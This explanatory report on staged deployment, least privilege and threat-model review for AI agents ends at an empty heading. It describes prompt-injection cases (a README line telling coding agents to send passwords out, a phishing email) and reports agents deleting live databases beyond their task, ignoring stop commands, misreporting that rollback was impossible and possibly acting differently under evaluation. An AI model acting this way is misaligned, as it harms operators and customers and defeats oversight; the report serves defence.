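# Staged deployment and repeated threat-model review for AI agents in high-stakes settings

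## AI agents, permissions and threat models

Staged deployment means giving an AI agent a narrow task, few permissions and close supervision at first, then widening the task and permissions only once there is evidence that the agent can handle those it already has. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Because it acts, the damage from a mistake or a hijacking grows with what the agent can access. Operators who follow this approach also keep a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong and which safeguards are meant to prevent it. They review it repeatedly because agents and the attacks on them both change fast. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in 2026, is the clearest official statement of this advice.

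### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, does those things. It gives the model a list of tools, carries out the tool calls that the model outputs, and feeds the results back in.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the process using Codex, a coding agent from the AI company OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. In the paper's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. Codex first assembles a prompt that includes general instructions and a list of tools for running commands, updating a written plan and searching the web, plus any tools the user has added. Codex also adds a description of which folders the agent can write to and when it must ask before running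 a command, and puts the user's request last.

The model's first useful output is a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then outputs either another tool call or a final message. Editing the file takes at least one more round. When the model outputs a final message stating that the diagram is in place, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

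The growing prompt serves as the agent's working memory. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls could fill this window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the prompt passes a set length.

One sentence from the user produces a chain of actions that the user never spelled out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The average prompt set off around ten actions, and some set off more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

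Bolin also mentions that Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the command-running tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. An operator therefore has to check an agent's permissions for each tool, because no single setting shows them all.

### Capability, permission and supervision

Discussions of how "autonomous" an agent is tend to conflate what the agent is capable of doing, what its operator lets it do, and how closely anyone monitors it.

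An agent's capability comes from its model and harness. A model that can write a working program can also write a command that deletes a company's database. A permission is something the operator has technically enabled the agent to do or read, and the command fails if the agent has no access to the database. A prompt instruction to leave the database alone is a weaker safeguard, because it works only as long as the model follows it. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person approving or reviewing its actions.

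Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, build a governance scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil that separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. They compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need someone's approval first. The scheme has five levels of capability and five levels of allowed autonomy. The organisation chooses an autonomy level no higher than the agent's capability allows, after weighing the possible impact of the agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and who answers for them. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay in the lowest three autonomy levels, where a person runs each task, takes the agent's advice or supervises its actions.

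Their "allowed autonomy" still combines permission with supervision. An agent at their second level can only advise, which is a limit on what it can do. At the third level it can act if a person approves the action, or if someone can reverse it or mitigate its effects, which is partly a rule about oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two. It describes an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but whose only tool is a calculator. That agent has a great deal of autonomy, although it can do almost nothing. Another agent has many tools but little autonomy, because it keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The paper also takes one agent through five roles for its user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer), keeping the model and tools fixed to show that supervision can vary on its own.

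In a staged deployment, an operator can loosen permissions and human approval separately. It can grant new permissions while a person still approves every step, or keep the same permissions and stop requiring approval. The second change can happen without anyone adopting it as policy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users still paid attention, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. But they had moved from checking actions beforehand to intervening partway, which works only when the harm is slow enough to catch.

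### Least privilege, blast radius and prompt injection

Least privilege is a rule from ordinary computer security that gives a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite two everyday violations, a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The extra access is a risk even if the agent works correctly, because anyone who takes control of the agent gets that access too.

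The blast radius is the most damage that one failure or compromise could do with the permissions in force. Its main advantage is that an operator can reduce it without being able to predict what the model will do, because it doesn't depend on how likely the failure is. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to include every key, access grant and logged-in session that the agent holds when assessing the blast radius. Each of these gives the agent access to another system, and may be missing from a list of its official tools.

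Prompt injection is an attack specific to systems built on language models. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In the README example, Codex placed the file's contents in the same prompt as the user's request. Anyone able to edit the file could have added a line telling coding agents to copy the user's passwords to a website, and the model would have received it alongside the legitimate text. Developers label parts of the prompt by rank, and models are trained to give higher-ranked parts more weight, but this training does not guarantee that they will. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an email version, in which a phishing message persuades an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. How much damage an attack can do depends on the agent's permissions. For example, an agent with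 no way to send data out cannot send the passwords anywhere.

Attackers can also give an agent instructions openly. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. An insider who is not on the privileged IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with little access gets a program with a lot of access to act on their behalf.

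A threat model records what needs protecting, who or what could harm it, by which routes, and which safeguards the operator is relying on. For the README agent, the things to protect are the source code and any passwords on the laptop. Harm could come from an outsider who can edit a project file, or from the agent's mistakes. The routes are the text the agent reads and the commands it runs, and the safeguards are the folder limits and the approval prompt. If the user later adds a route by connecting an email tool, or removes a safeguard by switching off approvals, the threat model is out of date. Red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system with permission in order to test it, is one way to check whether the threat model matches the real system.

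### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when an agent's failure could cause harm that is severe, is irreversible, or spreads faster than people can respond. These properties don't always occur together. A wrong dose of medicine may severely harm only one patient, while a faulty update may reach thousands of machines but do little harm to each.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate irreversibility with two agents. One saves changes to a code repository, where a person can restore earlier versions. The other generates and executes control commands for an industrial chemical process, where there is no earlier version to restore. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and on how hard the action is to reverse in practice, not on who authorised it. Human approval may stop a bad command before it runs, but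 it does not help restore the plant afterwards.

Most of what agents do today is less risky than this. In a sample of just under a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, Anthropic found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's own model assigned these labels, and it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. The riskier groups of calls included moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, so the average is a poor guide to what an agent would do in a hospital.

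### The six-agency guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and sorted the risks of agents into five kinds.

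Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, an attacker uses a minor tool to take over a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems and contracts. Design and configuration risks come from how the operator sets up the system. If software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up instead of at every action, an attacker who gets in later can exploit an approval that should have lapsed.

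Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something unexpected. An agent with the goal of keeping a server running might disable security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also count deception as a behaviour risk, and they warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. This possibility makes test results a less reliable basis for granting wider access.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw makes several agents keep re-planning and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, others treat these as true, and one picks a malicious tool that compromises the agents connected to it. Accountability risks arise when a failure is hard to trace. For example, if planning, retrieval and execution agents make a chain of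 small decisions that leads to a faulty payment, the scattered logs may not show which agent caused the error or who is responsible.

The agencies' advice on "progressive deployment" is to deploy agents in phases, increasing their access and autonomy at each phase and setting technical limits on their possible actions where necessary. People should continue to oversee and understand the system as its autonomy grows. Continuous evaluation should inform decisions to expand an agent's scope or to withdraw access and autonomy after failures.

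In this report, a stage is a period of deployment with a fixed set of permissions, users, tasks and supervision. A gate is the evidence and decision required before an agent moves to a wider stage. Demotion means returning an agent to a narrower stage after a failure or a change in risk. The agencies recommend all three, but they give no error rate, number of completed tasks or minimum period that would justify moving to the next stage.

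The paper's conclusion recommends that organisations deploy agents incrementally, starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and continuously assess them against evolving threat models. Until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. Continuous assessment is hard to schedule, so in practice operators need set events or dates that oblige them to review the threat model.

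The guidance seems inconsistent about whether agents should take high-stakes actions. In the introduction, the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But they go on to describe how to increase agents' access and autonomy in stages, and for "high stakes actions" they recommend human approval as well as agreement among several agents.

The two can be reconciled by reading the restriction as advice for the present and the steps as the way past it. The agencies want safeguards so that agents approved for low-risk tasks cannot *autonomously* progress to riskier ones, which leaves room for a person to move them, and "beginning with" low-risk tasks implies that something comes after. Another consistent reading is that the steps stay inside low-risk work, as when an agent that sorts support tickets begins to answer the simple ones, but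 this fits less of the text and leaves no staged route into high-stakes settings. The agencies never specify what evidence would lift the restriction, so a hospital or power company that wants to go further has to work that out for itself.

The British agency's companion advice, NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), came out two weeks later and makes the same two recommendations. The text, which New Business reprinted, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. It also tells them to start with tightly bounded pilots on clearly defined tasks and build confidence in the system before expanding its scope. It suggests first asking whether the job needs AI at all, or whether the organisation could simplify or drop the process.

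The NCSC's companion advice says that before connecting an agent to real systems or data, an organisation should settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These people need the power and the incentive to intervene. The advice also says that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. This is a minimum condition rather than a full deployment gate.

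On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, the NCSC published further interim advice. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC urged organisations to work out how much autonomy a system needs before deploying it, and not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier deployments, the NCSC recommended robust sandboxes and network connections that are closed by default where possible. It also said organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, and should regularly reassess whether the autonomy they have granted still matches the risk they are willing to accept.

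### How widely organisations use agents

Large companies are well past the pilot phase with AI agents in some areas. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. By contrast, OpenAI's own data, in TechRadar's *The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic*, show that agent use among small and medium-sized European businesses grew more than eightfold in under half a year. Both can be true because OpenAI measured the volume of use on its own products, while McKinsey asked organisations around the world whether they were scaling agents.

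Organisations may be becoming less willing to let AI agents act without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said their organisations either already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone or were building towards that within a year, compared with 56% in August. A fall this steep within a month may partly reflect who responded.

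## Why agents are started small

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a short reason for deploying agents in phases, which is that this limits the initial risk until operators and users understand the agent's limitations. The full argument has five premises:

1. Before deployment, nobody knows how often an agent will fail in real use.
2. Tests cover only part of real use.
3. Harm grows with the agent's permissions and with the number of tasks it does.
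4. Early use reveals failures cheaply.
5. Some harm is permanent.

If all five hold, an operator should find out how often the agent fails while its mistakes are still small and recoverable.

### What operators don't know before deployment

An agent's failure rate depends on its model, harness and tools, and on what people ask it to do, so a figure from the vendor or another organisation may not apply to a new deployment. Public incident records don't give a rate either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by a data-security company, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period. Even a rate an operator has measured can go out of date because the provider may update the model, as *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) points out.

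Testing reduces this uncertainty but leaves much of it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 standard safety tests. Only five run the agent in containerised or live systems, and 26 give it only a restricted set of tools. None systematically measures whether safety gets worse over a long interaction, and the analysis found no validation of test results against real incident data.

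An organisation can write better tests for its own system, but *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that two gaps will remain, because specifications leave requirements unstated and test data differs from real data. In its example, a coding agent has to build a fast key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The specification never says that the store must keep the values users send, because everyone takes that for granted, and the speed test generates its values by a predictable rule. A program that recalculated the values instead of storing them could pass the test and then fail for its first real customer. A stricter specification would help with the unstated requirement, but the test data would still be unlike real data. Even a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification would close neither gap.

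### Why small mistakes are worth having early

The expected harm from a stage is roughly the number of tasks, times the failure rate, times the average harm per failure. The operator doesn't know the failure rate, but it can choose the number of tasks and limit the harm from each failure by restricting the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent handles refunds and gets 1 in 100 wrong. If it can refund up to $50 per request and handles 1,000 requests, the expected loss is at most $500. With a limit of $5,000 and 100,000 requests, the expected loss could be as high as $5 million.

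Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes how, in September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling and shared his pickup address with the buyer. Robb had chosen "Always" when the agent asked for permission, but thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta denied that Muse had breached its privacy controls but said it would make the prompt clearer. This mistake cost little, but the same misunderstanding about a company's purchasing agent could have cost far more.

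*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) states that failures found in production cost orders of magnitude more than those found in "staging". Staging here means a test copy of a live system, which software teams use before release. A test copy is safer than even a small live pilot, but it can't replace the pilot because it has no real customers to expose gaps in the specification.

Early use teaches an operator only about failures that somebody notices. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in only 31% of runs. An AI model did the annotation, and because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents fail. But they do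 suggest that an operator who waits for agents to report their own errors will miss many of them.

Some errors also outlast the run. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent would not have restored the account's name. Returning the agent to its own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. Rollback can add to the damage, since a restored agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through.

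### How errors compound over a task

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any error ruins the result, the agent has a *pⁿ* chance of finishing correctly. Alenezi gives the example of a 95% success rate per step, which leads to success in only about 36% of 20-step tasks (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To finish 95% of those tasks correctly, the agent would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

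This formula gives a baseline, which real agents may beat or fall short of. Alenezi calls it an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade, but correlation can also raise the success rate. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong, but all the errors fall in one run out of twenty. Then 95% of its runs succeed. Agents can also recover from errors, for example by fixing code after a test fails.

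When an agent's early mistakes stay in its prompt, the model may also make more of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, resembled this pattern, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks, though it acknowledges that judging which step went wrong is partly subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that it is useful to start by assuming errors compound independently from step to step, but that nobody has confirmed this as a law. The evidence suggests instead that runs either go fine or fail catastrophically, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

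An operator therefore learns little about the worst runs from average accuracy per step, and needs to watch whole tasks. Short tasks are safer to start with. In the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. Someone who checked only the final answer would have found the error after the agent had built most of its work on it.

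### What a pilot is worth

A small trial can prevent many serious failures. Suppose an operator has 10,000 tasks for an agent and thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is reliable, with one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, and a 10% chance that it is unreliable, with one in 100. If the agent does all the tasks without a trial first, the expected number of serious failures is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. Ten of those come from the possibility that the agent is unreliable.

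Now suppose the operator runs a pilot of 300 tasks, reviews the results, and lets the agent do the other 9,700 only if there was no serious failure.

| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent | Weighted average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected failures with no pilot | 1.00 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Expected failures during the pilot | 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a clean pilot | 97.0% | 4.9% | 87.8% |
| Expected failures after the pilot | 0.94 | 4.76 | 1.32 |
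| Total expected failures with the pilot | 0.97 | 7.76 | 1.65 |

The figures for failures after the pilot account for the chance that the operator stops the agent. In total, the pilot cuts expected serious failures from 10.9 to about 1.65. Halting the pilot at the first failure, instead of running all 300 tasks, lowers the total to about 1.44 but carries a 3% chance of stopping a reliable agent that happened to fail early.

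Nearly all the pilot's benefit comes from the operator not knowing whether the agent is reliable. If the operator already knew that it was, the pilot would reduce expected failures only from 1 to 0.97, mostly by sometimes stopping a good agent. The pilot also works well here because the unreliable agent fails so much more often than the reliable one. If the unreliable agent failed once in 1,000 tasks instead of once in 100, it would have a 74% chance of passing, which is why a wider stage may need a much longer record without failures.

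The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, that somebody notices every serious failure, and that the pilot tasks are like the later ones. The last assumption failed for Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, in February 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. The OpenClaw agent worked correctly on a test mailbox, but when Yue connected it to her main one, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued despite her commands to stop.

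It also treats all serious failures as equally bad. If one failure could destroy the business, a pilot with the same permissions as full deployment could destroy it too. The operator has to restrict what the agent can do during the pilot as well as how many tasks it gets.

### Three cases of too much access

On 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do this, it looked for an access token, which works like a password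 for software, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

Railway restored the lost data within 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane that weekend, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Until then, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

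The token's permissions were the ones that mattered. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete storage. He complains that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Even one of these tokens, created to manage domains on the live service, might have been able to delete the live database. They limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted to limit which operations it allows.

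The agent was nominally already in a narrow stage, since its task concerned only the test copy. But only written instructions confined it to that stage, including a rule in its prompt against destructive commands. A stage that kept live credentials off the agent's machine would have prevented the loss, as would a delay on deletion. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident the company extended this to the API the agent had used.

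In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to make no changes. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* dates the incident to 18 July. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data, and in a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback had worked. An operator planning for recovery therefore needs to check what is possible without relying on the agent's account.

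The agent had write access to the live database from a development session, which was more permission than it needed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The code freeze was only an instruction, but either of these restrictions would have prevented the loss.

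In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. The instructions were to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the repairs went smoothly. The last involved clearing out an old test folder, which contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. The agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files, along with the stored history that could have restored them. This took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The only source is the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

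The agent needed to read the live files but not write to them. If the operating system had blocked writes to the live folder, the clean-up script would have hit an error when it followed the first link. Starting with fewer jobs would not have helped, because nothing in the first ten suggested that the eleventh would go wrong.

A backup that the agent can't reach makes a mistaken deletion much less serious. In November 2026, Claude was renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it deleted his syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude got them back because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

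Companies sometimes respond to such stories by blaming people's access settings rather than AI. Amazon did so after a 13-hour outage in December 2025, which reportedly began when its coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated a working environment. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company attributes the outage to an employee who had "broader permissions than expected". Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) adds that the agent normally needed approval from two people but had inherited its operator's elevated access. If Amazon's explanation is correct, it is a good argument for staged permissions, because any tool or employee can make a bad decision and the access settings determine how far the damage spreads.

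### The case against going slowly

These incidents made the news because they went badly. They show how broad access turns an error into a serious loss, but not the times it saved somebody a week of work. Even Crane told ABC News, days after losing his database, that he was "extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

Limiting a good agent's permissions delays useful work. In a commentary for SC Media, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks calls it a mistake to think that giving agents more permission makes work more efficient. That seems too strong, because an agent that can't release its own code has to wait for someone who can. Maor also warns that people who approve every action get tired and stop reading what they approve, so an operator can end up with the delay but without effective supervision.

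In the pilot example, there is about a 12% chance that the pilot will stop the agent, so on average the operator gives up around 1,180 of the remaining 9,700 tasks and avoids 9.25 serious failures. The pilot is therefore worthwhile if one serious failure does more harm than about 130 completed tasks do good. This ignores any harm from waiting for the pilot to finish, but it also assumes that the operator never fixes and restarts a stopped agent. A serious failure by an agent that can delete a company's records would easily do that much harm. One by an agent that sorts support tickets may well do less, and a formal pilot would then probably be a waste of time.

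Competition is another reason to hurry. A company that spends six months on pilots may lose customers to one that doesn't. This explains why companies skip stages better than it justifies skipping them, because other people often bear much of the loss. PocketOS's customers, for example, had no say in what its coding agent could access, but they spent their Saturday reconstructing bookings. A common minimum standard would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, since rivals would have to run pilots too.

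The objection is hardest to answer in cyber security, where attackers won't wait for defenders to finish a pilot. AI models are now finding serious software flaws faster than organisations can easily fix them. But the outages of November 2026 show that rushing is also dangerous. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that banking and National Security Agency sources told Congress that updates meant to protect systems from AI-assisted attacks had triggered outages. A congressional official described organisations pushing through "a lot of patches all at once". *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also links some of the failures to rushed security fixes. Updating software is only loosely comparable to giving agents new permissions, but in both cases, changing every system at once leaves no chance to learn from a failure in one before the others are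 exposed.

An agent that starts with few permissions can still be put to use early. A defender can give it read-only access to source code on the first day, have it look for flaws, and leave the fixes to people until there is evidence that the agent's own fixes are safe. A pilot of 300 tasks may take an agent only a day or two, although some failures take longer to show up. In an emergency, the operator can favour actions that are powerful but easy to reverse. For example, an agent that can disconnect a suspicious laptop from the network might sometimes interrupt an innocent person's work, but an administrator can reconnect the laptop in minutes. The operator can hold back permission to wipe laptops until later.

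## How permissions are limited and raised in steps

Operators can widen an agent's permissions in steps. At the first step, the agent can only read. At later steps it drafts actions for a person to carry out, then acts after a person approves, then acts alone within limits, and finally acts alone with people reviewing its work afterwards.

### A refund agent on the ladder

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week and wants an agent to deal with them. It might set these limits:

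| Stage | What the agent can do | Limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up the order and the refund policy, and log a recommendation | Records for the open request only; no payment tool; no way to message anyone | Staff decide every case themselves, then compare |
| Draft | Also write a reply and fill in a refund form | As above | A staff member sends the reply and issues the refund |
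| Act after approval | Submit refunds to the payment system | $50 each, one per order, original card only | A staff member approves each refund first |
| Act alone within limits | Issue refunds of up to $50 | As above, plus $1,000 a day in total | Staff handle anything larger |
| Act alone with later review | Issue refunds of up to $200 | One per order, original card only, $5,000 a day in total | Staff check all refunds over $100 and a random 5% of the rest the next day |

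In the read-only stage, the agent does no work for the shop, but the shop learns how often the agent would have disagreed with its staff. Reading still carries some risk, because a customer could hide an instruction in a complaint and get the agent to look up someone else's address. The shop therefore restricts the agent to the open request and gives it no way to message anyone.

An agent that only drafts refunds has no access to the payment system, so it can't issue one even if the approval software breaks. Once the agent can issue refunds after approval, a bug in the approval step could release money. The two arrangements look almost the same to the staff member, who clicks a button either way.

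Each limit on the payment tool blocks a particular failure. Without the rule of one refund per order, the agent could split a $500 refund into ten of $50. The rule that refunds go only to the original card stops someone who hijacks the agent from sending other customers' refunds to himself. The daily limit caps the loss if hundreds of small refunds go wrong at once. It has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate $1,000 limits could pay out $10,000.

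At the highest permission level, the damage an agent can do also depends on how quickly people review its work. If staff check Monday's refunds on Tuesday, the agent could issue up to $10,000 in wrong refunds before anyone stops it. The shop could have the payment system hold each refund for two days so staff can still cancel it. A 5% sample is also much better at finding repeated errors than rare ones. It has a 5% chance of including any single wrong refund, but a 90% chance of including at least one of 45 wrong refunds (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90).

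An agent can have different permissions for different tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, set permissions for its IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent acts once the user confirms its proposal, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

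Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, which seems too generous. An administrator can reset a password again, but can't undo what an impostor read after the first reset. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor is the one confirming. An operator should ask whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

### How published scales rank agents

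Several published scales rank agents by autonomy, but their numbers don't match. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, and an agent that needs a person's approval for every action has the least autonomy of the four. On the scale that Zheng and colleagues built for ExxonMobil, the same agent could be at the third of five levels, above agents that only give advice.

The scales also measure different things. Feng and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, rank agents by the user's role. At their second level, the user and agent share the work, and the user can take over at any point. At the third, the agent does the planning, and the user can comment, pause it or ask for changes but may have no way to take over directly. This ranking is useful for designing supervision, but a refund agent would have the same level with a $50 limit as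 with a $5,000 one. They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, which would help a company that buys an agent but can't inspect it.

Under the scheme from Zheng and colleagues, if the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the organisation should redesign the application before deploying it. The informal names for the levels run from "hands on" to "mind off". At the fourth level, people set goals and constraints but no longer approve individual actions, so a failure is more likely to come from a badly designed constraint than from a lapse in supervision.

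IMDA plots agents on two axes, action-space (roughly, permissions) and autonomy. One of its example agents can search and read any file by itself but can't change any. Another can change files and browse the web, but needs a person's approval at each step or must follow a fixed procedure. IMDA's measure of autonomy also includes how detailed the agent's instructions are, although an agent may fail to follow them.

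The pharmaceutical company MSD uses its own five levels to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets. According to IMDA, agents at the lower levels go through a light process, while those at the higher levels need architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

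### Changing one setting at a time

A stage combines settings for tools, data, users, spending, reversibility, duration and supervision. Suppose that in the same week the shop stops requiring human approval for small refunds, opens the agent to overseas customers and connects it to the loyalty-points system. If wrong refunds then double, the cause could be any one of these changes or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. If the shop had made only one change, it would know where to look first and what to reverse, though it would still have to rule out outside causes, such as a model update or the Christmas rush.

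Making three changes one at a time, with two weeks of observation after each, takes six weeks, while making them all at once takes two. A shop that needs to move faster could try each change on a different group of customers and compare the error rates.

Some failures only appear when permissions combine. An agent may be safe if it reads private records but deals only with staff, or if it reads strangers' messages but has no access to private information. If the operator gives one agent both kinds of access and lets it send email, a stranger can try to make it send the records out. The operator therefore has to reassess how much damage the whole agent could do after each change, even a small one.

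IMDA recommends rolling out an agent gradually by controlling who can use it, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Its main government example is GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services. GovTech gave its staff two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on less critical systems with lower levels of data access. They also could not use MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data.

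During this phase, GovTech built the controls it would need for the next one. It set up central logging, tested a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox, and had red teams attack the safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the account, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech's own developers, who have the most experience with the agents, get MCP access to each new tool first, starting with the design tool Figma.

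The second phase also loosens supervision. Developers can choose a sandbox in which the agent runs some commands without asking for approval, because constant requests burdened the people approving them. Because users, tools and approvals all change in this phase, GovTech will need good logs to tell which change caused a problem. The published account includes no failure rate or threshold for starting the second phase, so it is more useful as a guide to ordering the steps than to deciding when to take them.

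### Limits the model can't override

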